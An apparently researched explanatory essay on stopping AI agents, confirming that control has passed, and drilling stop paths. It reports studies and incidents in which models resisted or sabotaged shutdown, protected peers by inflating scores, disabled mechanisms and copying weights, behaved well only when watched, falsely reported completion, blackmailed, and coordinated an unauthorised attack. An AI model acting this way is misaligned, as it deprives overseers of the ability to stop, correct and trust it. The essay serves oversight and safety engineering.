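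The opposite mistake is to treat a model's statement that it would resist shutdown as actual resistance. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for ordinary-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. They found 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the data predicted its effect correctly in only 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A company that trains an agent further on its own data could therefore change how the agent responds to a stop request without noticing. But Ye and colleagues graded written answers to prompts, so their results don't show whether a model would act on what it wrote.

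Perez explains that resistance in a model's output takes effect only if the harness carries it out, so a person can stop the agent by withdrawing the harness's permissions, whatever the model writes. Operators should use the reply to learn what the agent intended and the harness's record to learn what it did.

### What to put in the request

The law gives operators little guidance on what a stop request should contain. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when work may resume. The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but it does not specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence. A company has to settle these points before it needs to stop a system.

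The experiments support including four items:

- **Who is asking.** The request should name an authorised person or role, and the agent should be able to confirm it. Since few of Qwen's suspicious responses used the optional check, it would be safer for the harness to verify the signature itself and deliver the result along with the request.
- **What has to stop, and how.** "Stop" could refer to the current command, the whole task or everything the agent has started. The request should settle this and name the action that counts as stopping, because Gemini sometimes failed by trying to comply in the wrong way.
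- **Its priority.** The request should rank stopping above finishing the task and above earlier instructions. Grok 4's fall from 67 to 2 per cent is the clearest evidence for this item.
- **What happens to unfinished work.** Several models carried on in order to save or submit what they had done. If the harness has already saved the work, the request should mention it.

For the database migration, the message might read: "The on-call engineer is taking over the customer-table migration. Stop the migration and every process you started for it, using the stop command. This takes priority over completing the migration and over all earlier instructions. The harness has saved your work and will return the servers to the old table." Nobody has tested this exact text, and the evidence for its parts comes from different models and tasks.

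The operator can prepare most of the message before the work starts, so that an engineer under pressure only has to press a button. The priority rule should also appear in the agent's original instructions. Palisade and DeepMind put it there in the experiments where it worked. The operator should try it in both the user's message and the system prompt, because its position affected the result.

Everything in the request should be true. The cancellation notice worked well, but it is false if the engineer intends to finish the migration by hand. An agent that can read the company's task list may find that out, and it would then have a reason to doubt the next request.

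### From a recorded session to a live process

In their experiments, Biyani and colleagues gave models recordings of earlier work and blocked any task command a model issued in response, so there was no running process to stop. They note that a reply choosing to stop does not establish that an agent would have shut down for good. They also did not test whether an agent would try to prevent the request from being sent, so an agent that talked its operator out of sending it would get a perfect score.

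Some of the models may also have recognised the test. The researchers had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. SWE-chat sessions averaged 0.43 before the request to stop and 0.79 with it, while the benchmark sessions scored above 0.9 throughout. In a separate set of labelled transcripts, those from ordinary use averaged 0.81, and a cut-off of 0.95 correctly separated tests from ordinary use about nine times in ten. The SWE-chat sessions therefore looked much like genuine work to the judging models, even with the request included, but the tested models may have seen them differently.

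These experiments therefore measure how often a model complies with a stop request it has received, which is one part of a takeover. The results are useful to anyone whose stop path depends on a command to the model, but they provide no evidence about a stop path that withdraws the agent's credentials, or about programs the agent started earlier that keep running after it stops.

The handback is even further from what the experiments cover. Suppose the engineer interrupts the migration after the agent has switched three of the six servers. If the agent stops immediately, this would count as a success under Biyani and colleagues' scoring, even though new orders are now going to two different tables. If the agent first takes 20 seconds to switch the servers back to the old table, as the migration's release rule permits, this would count as a failure. An experimenter would have to check the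 servers to find out which response left the engineer better off.

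## Confirming that control has passed, with one agent or many

An engineer who starts repairing a database while an agent is still changing it can make matters worse, much as the first officer at Nagoya did by pushing against an engaged autopilot. The person taking over therefore needs to know that the automation has disengaged before acting on the task. In an aircraft, a light and a sound signal that the autopilot has disengaged. An agent's own reply is poor evidence that it has stopped, although it is the obvious thing to rely on.

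### The autopilot warning

Section 25.1329(j) of the US rules for large aeroplanes requires a visual and an audible warning to each pilot after the autopilot disengages. The warning must be timely and unlike any other in the cockpit. The FAA requires this because a pilot has to take manual control at once, whether the crew disengaged the autopilot or it disengaged by itself. The sound should last long enough for the crew to recognise it, but not so long that it stops them talking to each other. A pilot can silence it by pressing the disconnect button, which also shows that somebody has noticed.

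The FAA considers two signs of disengagement inadequate. The first is the position of the selector switch, which shows what somebody requested but not what the system did. The second is the disappearance of the steering cues that the flight director displays for the pilot. The cues disappear when the flight director is off, but also when its guidance is invalid. In software, a dashboard button that reads "stopped" is like the switch position, because it shows only the request. A log with no new entries is ambiguous in the same way as missing cues. The agent may have stopped or be waiting for a slow command to finish, or the logging may have broken.

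The FAA also recommends warning the crew before the autopilot disengages if the aircraft would then lurch, for example because it is persistently out of trim. The pilots at Nagoya needed this information. Similarly, the engineer running the database migration needs to know, before the agent stops responding, that three of the six servers are writing to the new table.

All these alerts come from the system that disengages. The FAA's definition of a flight guidance system includes its alerts and status displays as well as its computers and motors. Relying on them works for an autopilot because it has no goals that a false report of release would serve. The pilot can also confirm the release within moments, by feeling the controls move freely and seeing the aircraft respond. An engineer at a keyboard gets no such physical feedback and has to look for evidence of the release.

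### Why the agent's word is weak evidence

When an agent reports that it has stopped everything, it relies on the information it has at that moment, which may no longer include a program it started in the background an hour ago. The report can therefore be false even though the agent is cooperating. Biyani and colleagues found that agents may also agree to stop without doing so. *Agents of Chaos* examined agents that operate continuously and can modify their own infrastructure. In several cases, the agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

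An agent can try to stop but fail. Hindustan Times reports that, in an incident Anthropic disclosed, evaluators mistakenly left a test connected to the internet. After its attempts to abort failed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed an outside organisation's system and read a user's personal information.

Some illustrative numbers show how little a reassuring reply adds. Suppose something is still running after 10 per cent of stops. The agent always reports a clean stop when there was one, and also reports one in 80 per cent of the cases where something is still running. The chance that something is running despite the report is then

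0.1 × 0.8 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 8 per cent

which is hardly lower than the 10 per cent the engineer started with. Now suppose the engineer instead queries the systems, and the query misses 5 per cent of leftovers. If it finds nothing, the chance that something is running falls to 0.1 × 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05), or about 0.6 per cent.

The query has this advantage only if the agent can't influence the answer. An agent with administrator rights on a server could, in principle, change what the server's list of running programs displays. The engineer should read the state through an account that the agent doesn't control, preferably from a system one level below the server, such as the cloud provider's console.

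### What to check after release

Five kinds of activity can outlast an agent that has stopped:

| Check | What may continue | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Running processes | A copying program that the agent started in the background | The operating system's process list on every machine the agent could reach |
| Scheduled jobs | A clean-up script set to run at 2 a.m. | The schedulers on those machines and at the cloud provider |
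| Unfinished transactions | An open transaction that locks customer records, so that the engineer's corrections have to wait | The database server's list of sessions and locks |
| Access rights | Keys and tokens that the agent received, copied or created | The systems that issue and accept them |
| Delegated work | Other agents, and tasks waiting in a queue | The harness's record of the agents it started, and the queues themselves |

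It makes sense to deal with access rights first, because a leftover program with working credentials can create new jobs while the engineer is still listing the old ones. Closing an account may not be enough, since some systems accept a token until it expires. The engineer can test this by trying a harmless read with the agent's old credentials. A refusal is evidence that the credentials no longer work, whereas an empty log shows only that nothing has used them recently. The engineer's own accounts have to stay open throughout. In the second 737 MAX crash, cutting off the automatic trim also disabled the pilots' electric trim switches.

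The process list shows only what is currently running, so the schedulers need checking too. If a job runs for 30 seconds every hour, a single check at a random moment has a 1 in 120 chance of catching it. Files that have never run also need checking. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI disclosed a case in November in which an agent, after its context was reset, wrote scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, so they would not have appeared in a process list, but a person or a scheduled job could have run them later.

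Checking the whole list may take longer than the engineer has. In the earlier example, the engineer had 2 minutes to spare before the invoices went out. If the agent takes 20 seconds to return the servers to the old table, 100 seconds remain for confirmation. The engineer should use that time to check the agent's credentials, its open database sessions, and any jobs due before the invoices go out, because these could still change a price by then. The script set for 2 a.m. can wait until afterwards.

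The Australian Government partly addresses this in an addendum on agents to its technical standard for AI. Statement 41 requires agencies that shut down an AI system to securely decommission or repurpose all computing resources dedicated to it, including shared components. For agents, this means shutting down each agent's processes, decommissioning its data or memory, and removing or repurposing the tools, logs and resources unique to it. It makes sense to include memory because an agent that restarts with its old notes may resume the old task.

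But Statement 41 is about retiring a system permanently. During a takeover, the engineer needs the agent's logs and memory to find out what it was doing, so deleting them would ruin the handback. It is better to copy them, put them out of the agent's reach and decide later what to delete. The statement also doesn't mention unfinished transactions or work that an agent has passed to others, and a takeover procedure has to cover both.

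### The OpenClaw email case

OpenClaw is an AI agent program that people run on their own computers and connect to accounts such as email. Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", had connected it to her email. On 23 February 2026 she posted on X that she had told it to confirm before acting and then watched it rapidly delete her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone, and according to the post, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she had to run to her Mac mini to do so.

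Reports differ on the damage. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports that the agent deleted over 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page reports only that the agent attempted to delete emails despite her commands to stop. Both rest on Yue's own account. The mail server's record of deletions would settle the number and would be better evidence than anything the agent said about it.

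Yue's explanation is that her main inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the software compresses the text so that the agent can continue. For example, 400 emails of 500 tokens each would fill a window of 200,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process). An instruction to confirm before acting can get lost in the compression, and the model then carries on as though it had never received the instruction.

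This diagnosis is plausible, but it comes from the user, Yue, who did not present it as complete. When another user suggested that OpenClaw might have had instructions to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, and that she hadn't worked that part out.

Compaction also explains only the first half of the incident. A lost instruction would explain why the agent deleted emails without asking, but it explains less well why the agent continued after Yue told it to stop, because her messages were the newest text in the session. The harness may have held her messages until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have received them and carried on. A record of when each message reached the model would show which happened.

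A machine may keep control because of resistance, a malfunction, a designed delay or a misunderstanding. Malfunction fits this case best, because a safeguard disappeared during routine operation and the remote stop path didn't work. Nobody had authorized the agent to delay stopping in order to avoid a hazard, and an order to stop deleting is hard to misunderstand. The reports contain no sign that the agent acted against Yue or tried to prevent her from stopping it. But they don't rule out a drive to finish the task, so the classification is provisional for the second half of the case.

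The agent later apologised and promised not to do it again. If that promise is stored only in the conversation, the next compaction can remove it as easily as the original instruction. A harness that blocks every deletion until the user clicks "confirm" would work regardless of what the model's context has lost. Reaching the computer stopped the deletions, but it would not by itself have withdrawn the agent's access to the mailbox, which is a separate item on the checklist.

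### Stop orders that pass through other agents

An agent can divide a large job among other agents and supervise them. A person who wants to stop the job may then send one order to the supervisor and let it pass the order on. Suppose the supervisor does so 98 per cent of the time, and each of 40 workers stops 99 per cent of the time when told to. If these failures are independent, the chance that all 40 stop is

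0.98 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.66

In about a third of takeovers, at least one agent would still be working. If the workers are copies of one model, they will tend to fail together, so incomplete stops would be rarer but would leave more agents running. In either case, a message from the supervisor that "the team has stopped" does not prove that every agent has stopped, so the harness has to account for each one by name.

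The FAA applies a similar principle to aircraft with several autopilot channels. If one channel disengages, the crew should get an alert even though the others are still engaged. The level of alert depends on whether the crew may need to act promptly or only needs to know.

So far, we have assumed that the supervisor might fail to pass on the order by accident, but it might also decide not to pass it on. Experiments on how an agent responds to its own shutdown can't measure this second possibility, because here the supervisor has to carry out another agent's shutdown.

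### The Berkeley and Santa Cruz study

In April, Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz about AI models protecting each other from shutdown, which the researchers call peer-preservation. Yujin Potter and colleagues gave seven models office tasks that, done properly, would lead to the shutdown of another model. In one task, the model had to score another agent's answers, which were bad enough to fail, and it had information that a low score would shut that agent down. In a variant of this task, it could also edit the file that controlled the shutdown. In another task, it had to clear files from a server that held the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody told the models to protect the other model or rewarded them for doing so.

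*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) lists the four kinds of misbehaviour the researchers recorded. Models inflated the peer's scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism, complied only while they believed someone was monitoring them, or copied the peer's weights to another server. Every model did at least some of these things. Gemini 3 Pro went furthest, disabling the shutdown in up to 95 per cent of trials and copying the weights in up to 97 per cent when it had reason to trust the peer. The rates were much lower when the record showed the peer had been uncooperative, but the behaviour did not disappear.

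Dietrich also reports that Gemini 3 Flash tampered with its *own* shutdown in 2.3 per cent of trials when alone, and in nearly all trials when a peer was present. If that is right, testing a single agent could badly underestimate how often the same model tampers in a group. But this model's figures are unstable. When other researchers repeated parts of the study, their results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. The original team also got different results when it reran the model with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model in between.

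That replication covered five of the seven models and confirmed the general direction of the result, with models bending the rules more for peers with a good record. In another test, the peer was a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested protected the human about as much as they protected the AI. The results therefore fit a broader reluctance to harm a colleague and don't show a loyalty among AI systems. That reluctance is attractive in a person, but it still leaves the operator with an agent that hasn't stopped.

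Fortune (2026) reports that earlier work at Google DeepMind found that models hardly ever sabotaged their own shutdown unless the prompt stressed the importance of achieving the goal, and that companies almost never write such prompts. Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. This rules out that explanation for the peer results, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers still built each task so that honest work would end in a shutdown.

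Unlike the others, Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly, calling the shutdown "unethical" and arguing that the peer deserved an appeals process. Dietrich considers this safer than covert sabotage because the operator learns of the objection and can revise the order or find another way to carry it out. In a takeover, neither response stops the other agent, and the main advantage of an open refusal is that it saves time. An engineer who reads a refusal can turn to another stop path within seconds, whereas one who reads a false confirmation may not discover the problem until the next set of orders goes missing.

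In Dietrich's system, a supervising model weighs the assessments of three others. His remedy is to hide the models' names from the supervisor, which is easy to do, but he has not tested it. The result with human employees suggests that it may achieve little, because models protected a colleague who wasn't an AI. An operator would probably also have to hide the record of past cooperation, which the supervisor may need for its ordinary work.

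### The Stuttgart and Oxford study

Etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), which draws on a report by the German technology site Golem.de, describes an experiment by researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, among them Thilo Hagendorff. They gave groups of agents no task except to explore their environment, where the agents could find a mechanism for shutting down one of the group. Across 17 models, agents sabotaged the mechanism in 38.3 per cent of runs, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs. Some tried to alter the shutdown scripts or delete files that the scripts needed.

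The headline of Stuttgarter Zeitung's interview with Hagendorff, *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord*, describes agents sabotaging "their own" shutdown and speaking of murder. The summary beneath it attributes the sabotage to 38 per cent of agents. According to etailment's fuller account, the sabotage occurred in 38 per cent of runs, and the agent facing shutdown was another member of the group. Interference with a partner's shutdown is the kind that would break a relayed stop order.

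A drive to finish a task can't explain these results, since the agents had no task that the shutdown would interrupt. This also takes the study beyond the experiments of Biyani and colleagues, who note that their own tests cover only resistance in pursuit of goals given to the agent in its instructions. Several changes to the set-up affected the rate:

- More agents, or a shutdown that seemed more final, increased it.
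- An explicit ban on interfering reduced it but did not eliminate it.
- It was lower when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger to the group.
- Presenting shutdown as a routine event reduced it considerably.
- An unrelated task almost eliminated it, but the rate rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown.

The effect of routine wording supports the earlier suggestion that dramatic stop requests prompt dramatic behaviour. An idle agent that explores a computer and finds a script for permanently ending its partner is in a situation much like the opening of a story. If this reading is right, the 38.3 per cent figure is weak evidence about how agents processing invoices would behave. The near absence of sabotage among agents with an unrelated task is consistent with this.

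The last result suggests a risk in relaying stop orders through a supervisor agent. A supervisor that has to stop its workers meets two of the conditions under which interference was more common, because its task triggers a shutdown and it usually knows the workers well. An operator could give the job to an agent that has never worked with the others, but it is simpler to use a short program in the harness that withdraws every worker's credentials, and the program has no relationship with the workers that might lead it to interfere.

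### Why obedient agents may not stop as a group

A group of agents can also fail to stop even if each member would obey a stop order given to it alone. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) extends the off-switch game to several agents and concludes that individually corrigible agents can become collectively incorrigible once each takes the others' choices into account.

An example that is not part of the paper's analysis shows how this can happen. Two agents share a migration, in which one moves the records and the other redirects the servers. If both stop when told to, each values the outcome at 7. If both carry on, each values it at 4. If only one stops, the records and the servers no longer match, and each values the outcome at 0. Each agent would rather they both stopped, but an agent that expects the other to carry on does better by carrying on too, because it gets 4 instead of 0.

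If an agent believes the other will stop with probability q, stopping is worth 7q to it and carrying on is worth 4 × (1 − q). It stops only if q is greater than 4/11, or about 36 per cent. An engineer who quietly sends the order to one agent at a time may leave each agent's q below that level. Sending the order to both at once and telling each that the other has received it helps raise q. If the engineer cuts off both through the harness, neither agent needs to predict what the other will do.

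### The July 2026 incident and the problem of counting agents

Before stopping a group of agents, an operator has to know which agents belong to it. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating agents on cybersecurity tasks when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

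News reports often described the agents as having gone rogue. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. The word also obscures whether anyone had told the agents to stop. According to Hindustan Times, the break-in ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. OpenAI could hardly have ordered the agents to stop an attack it hadn't noticed, and nothing in these accounts shows that they resisted a stop order. OpenAI called their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluation, and METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the scoring worked. The incident is evidence of failed containment and late detection, but it doesn't show what the agents would have done if someone had asked for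 control.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", went further at a conference in November, saying that OpenAI had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to the agents. If so, the agents may have controlled some of the equipment OpenAI would have used to stop them. That would be a serious weakness in the stop path even if no agent used that control to resist.

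The message board is the most instructive part for confirming a release. An operator who believed the agents were isolated would have stopped the one that misbehaved and considered the matter closed, but any agent that had read its messages could have continued its work. Among 1,200 agents there are 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 possible pairs, far too many to inspect for private contacts. A shared board is one place, and an operator who knows it exists can cut it off quickly. The operator can find it by checking where the agents can write and which of those places other agents can read.

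To stop such a group safely, the operator must withdraw every agent's tools and network access at the same moment, so that no agent can hand its work to another. The harness should then check the list of agents it started against the list of those it has cut off, and someone should search for any additional agents that those agents started. The operator needs to freeze the shared boards and queues but keep their contents, which may be the only record of who was doing what. An operator who has never rehearsed this shutdown with a full-sized group has little idea how long it takes or how many agents it misses.

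## Testing that an agent yields before relying on it

In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a rehearsal called a stand-down drill. An organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and stopped all activity. It runs the drill while the agents are working as a team, and gives them no system access until it is sure they will obey. The article justifies testing the whole team by citing the July incident at OpenAI, in which agents that were meant to work separately coordinated through a message board.

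Testers can check access and activity with the earlier checklist for confirming a release. But if the harness withdraws the agents' credentials as the order goes out, the agents will stop whether or not they would have obeyed. To test both stop paths, the order and the cut-off, testers therefore need two versions of the drill. In one, they send the order and leave the credentials working for a minute. In the other, they withdraw access without sending an order and watch whether the agents find another way in. If an agent ignores an order, the testers should trigger the cut-off during the same run, because separate tests would miss cases where both stop paths fail.

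### Choosing the conditions

The right response to an interruption depends on the stage of the task. For the database migration, testers would interrupt the agent while it is copying rows, after it has switched three of the six servers, and when it has almost finished deleting the old table. The migration's release rule allows a short delay only in the second case. The testers should also pick some moments at random, because engineers who choose every moment will choose states they have already thought about.

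Testers should send the prepared message in some trials and, in others, what a hurried engineer might type, such as "stop, wrong table". They should test one agent alone and then as many as the company will use at once, with some of the agents waiting for slow commands to finish. The tests should use the same version of the harness, tools and permissions that the company will use in service. Some sessions should last long enough for the harness to compress the agent's context, because Summer Yue's agent apparently lost an instruction that way.

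Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, adds that a contractor should be able to show what happens when an input becomes unreliable, an outside service fails, or an operator withdraws permission halfway through a task. Some tests should set a task that the agent can't finish without exceeding its permissions. An agent that finishes it anyway has failed the test.

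Testers also have to repeat each combination of conditions many times, because AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, as participants noted in a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also discussed tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an agent failure. These can show whether anyone knows who may order a stop, but they provide no evidence about the agent.

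### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Release time | Time from the person's request to the last action on the task | The harness's clock and the logs of the systems the agent was changing |
| Actions after the request | Number of tool calls and changes after the request, with permitted closing actions counted separately | The same logs, including those of any program the agent started |
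| State at handback | Whether the task is in the safe state that the release rule names, and whether the person can continue from there | Direct queries to the systems, and questions to the person taking over |
| Share of refusals | Trials in which the agent did not release control as the rule requires, divided by all trials | The three measures above |

The last definition includes agents that keep working after saying nothing or agreeing to stop, because few agents that fail to stop openly refuse. Testers can measure the state at handback by asking an engineer who hasn't followed the task which table new orders are going to. The time the engineer takes to answer correctly is also an estimate of the time to regain control.

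Tests of release time need to report the maximum as well as the average. If an agent takes 1 second to stop in 299 trials and 60 seconds in one, the average is 1.2 seconds, which is within a 3-second limit even though the agent exceeded that limit by 57 seconds in one trial. Eurasia Review likewise warns against averages that hide occasional delays beyond a safety deadline.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop any job on its research infrastructure. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job sends its identification number whenever it needs output from a model. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop instruction, the engine denies the job any further output within 35 seconds, the maximum OpenAI has published. The delay occurs because the system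 temporarily stores earlier authorisations to handle the volume of requests.

At the rate used earlier, 40 agents each making 2 tool calls a second would make 2,800 calls in 35 seconds. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying process may continue running after it loses access to the model, so the release time can be longer than 35 seconds. For example, a script that deletes files can keep deleting them without the model. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent results for the system under different operating conditions.

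The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring program triggers the stop. In September, an OpenAI research model found a way around the internet restrictions in its training environment. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a company rule, announced in August, that a flagged process must be halted unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

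A drill that starts timing when someone presses the button would have missed this problem. Some drills should therefore begin with a planted alert and no instructions to the staff on duty. This shows how long people take to notice the alert, decide what to do and find the control, which may be far longer than the agent takes to stop.

### What 300 trials without a refusal show

Suppose an agent refuses a fixed but unknown share p of requests, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no refusal in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For 300 trials,

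(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If an agent's true refusal rate were above 1 per cent, 300 trials without a refusal would occur less than one time in twenty. A company that makes 2,000 requests a year could therefore still expect up to 20 refusals a year (2,000 × 0.01) from an agent that never refused in testing. Statisticians approximate this upper bound on the rate as 3/n, where n is the number of trials without a refusal, and call this the rule of three.

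| Trials, none with a refusal | Approximate upper bound | Most refusals to expect in 2,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

The first and last rows match the thresholds in the earlier calculation of when a safety remedy is worth its cost. If a failed takeover costs 10,000, about 60 clean trials are enough to show that the remedy probably isn't worthwhile, compared with about 6,000 trials if a failed takeover costs 1,000,000.

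A single refusal in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. If the developers then reword the agent's instructions, they need 300 new trials without a refusal to claim a bound of 1 per cent. They cannot repeat only the failed trial, because the other 299 results came from a system with the old instructions. Eurasia Review recommends a fresh assessment after any new model, added tool, wider permission or change in how agents delegate work. A company that rents its model should also reassess after any update by the supplier.

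The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions tested. Three stages of the task, two wordings and two group sizes make 12 combinations, so 300 trials allow 25 for each. Zero refusals in 25 trials give an upper bound of 11 per cent for that combination. If a full group refused 10 per cent of hurried requests near the end of the task and never refused otherwise, the tests would have a 7 per cent chance of showing no refusals. The average refusal rate over all 12 combinations would be under 1 per cent, but a company whose real emergencies mostly happen near the end could face a much higher rate. A bound of 1 per cent for every combination would take 3,600 trials.

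Test conditions can also make agents look worse than they would in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* cautions against reading this as a failure rate for commercial products, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some of the suppliers' safeguards.

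### Copies of one model

Suppose testers run 10 drills, each with 30 copies of the same model, and every copy stops when told to. If the copies in a drill always behave alike, those 300 stops count as only 10 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

Usually the copies will agree only partly. For groups of m agents, a standard approximation divides the number of responses by

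1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two agents in the same drill, from 0 if they behave independently to 1 if they always behave alike. With 30 agents and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9. The 300 responses then count as about 77, and the bound rises from 1 to about 4 per cent. Even a weak correlation therefore matters in a large group. The drills can't supply the value of ρ if no agent refuses, because refusals that never happened can't show whether they would have happened together.

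For the same number of agents, many small drills provide more information about the average refusal rate than a few large ones. But small drills may miss behavior that occurs only in large groups, so testers need both. They should count each large drill as one trial when estimating how often the whole group stops.

### When the agent recognises the drill

A model may be able to behave well because it is being tested, since it reads the request and its context. A relay, the electrically operated switch in many emergency-stop circuits, can't do this. It opens when the current through its coil stops, whether the person at the button is running a test or has a sleeve caught in the machine. Engineers still have to test relays at realistic temperatures and with realistic wear.

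The effect on the statistics can be large. Suppose an agent recognises a share r of the drills and always yields in those, but refuses a share p of all other requests. The refusal rate in the drills is then only (1 − r) × p. Three hundred trials without a refusal limit this product to about 1 per cent, so

p ≤ 1% / (1 − r)

If the agent recognises 90 per cent of the drills, it could refuse 10 per cent of real requests, or 200 out of 2,000. If it recognises 99 per cent, the 300 trials provide almost no evidence of how it will respond to real requests. More trials of the same kind add evidence only when the agent fails to recognise them as drills.

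This is the worst case, because a model that recognises a test may behave no differently. It may even behave worse, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook a shutdown notice for part of a puzzle. But there is good evidence that models can often recognise tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use. Given one from each group, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. The models that judged Biyani and colleagues' recordings in 2026 also rated the benchmark sessions as likely tests.

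It is harder to establish whether recognising a test changes behaviour. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it stated that the situation was a test, but the less believable runs may also have differed in other ways. An Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence of cause. When researchers suppressed the internal activity they associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. The experiment did not specifically test how the model responds to stop requests.

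Testers can make drills harder to recognise by using the company's own harness and ordinary tasks, and by interrupting at irregular times. They should also keep the scenarios out of the model's training data, since a model trained on a drill may learn only how to pass that drill. The best trials are real takeovers, in which engineers take over randomly chosen pieces of genuine work, because the agent then has no drill to recognise.

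No number of trials can make an organisation sure that an agent will stop, and trials without system access omit the conditions that matter most. This makes Homeland Security News Wire's advice to withhold access until the organisation is sure impractical. A reasonable compromise is to begin with a copy of the organisation's systems, then give the agent permissions on real work where a failed attempt to take back control would do little harm, and extend them as successful attempts accumulate. Because an agent could still yield while little is at stake and wait for wider permissions, the organisation also needs a way to stop it that works without its cooperation.

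### Telling an agent to resist

Testers can check such a stop path without knowing the agent's goals. They run the agent in a sealed copy of the system, instruct it to keep working by any means available, and then try to cut it off. Because the agent has been told to resist, recognising the test gives it no reason to yield. The result shows whether the stop path works against an agent with the same abilities.

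US government agencies recommend something similar. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving highly capable agents, which the government calls "super intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise operators to have both people and AI systems attack the control measures before deployment, but to use AI systems only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems.

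Tests should include human testers because a model might not try its hardest. A person who knows the harness can look for forgotten accounts or a way to renew an expired credential, and has no reason to hide a success. Testers can also replay incidents, which the agencies suggest doing after a control failure to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it.

The rule of three does not apply to these tests, because failed attempts to evade a cut-off are not a random sample of what future agents will try. Three hundred of them may all miss the same weakness. One successful attempt is far more informative, because it reveals something to repair.

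### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the procedure must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state", so a button that left the system in a dangerous state would not comply. But the article does not set a time limit for releasing control or an acceptable failure rate, require a drill, or mention a system that acts against the stop.

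The obligation does not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Both dates are fixed, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Many agents will never be subject to Article 14, since moving a company's customer records is not by itself a high-risk use.

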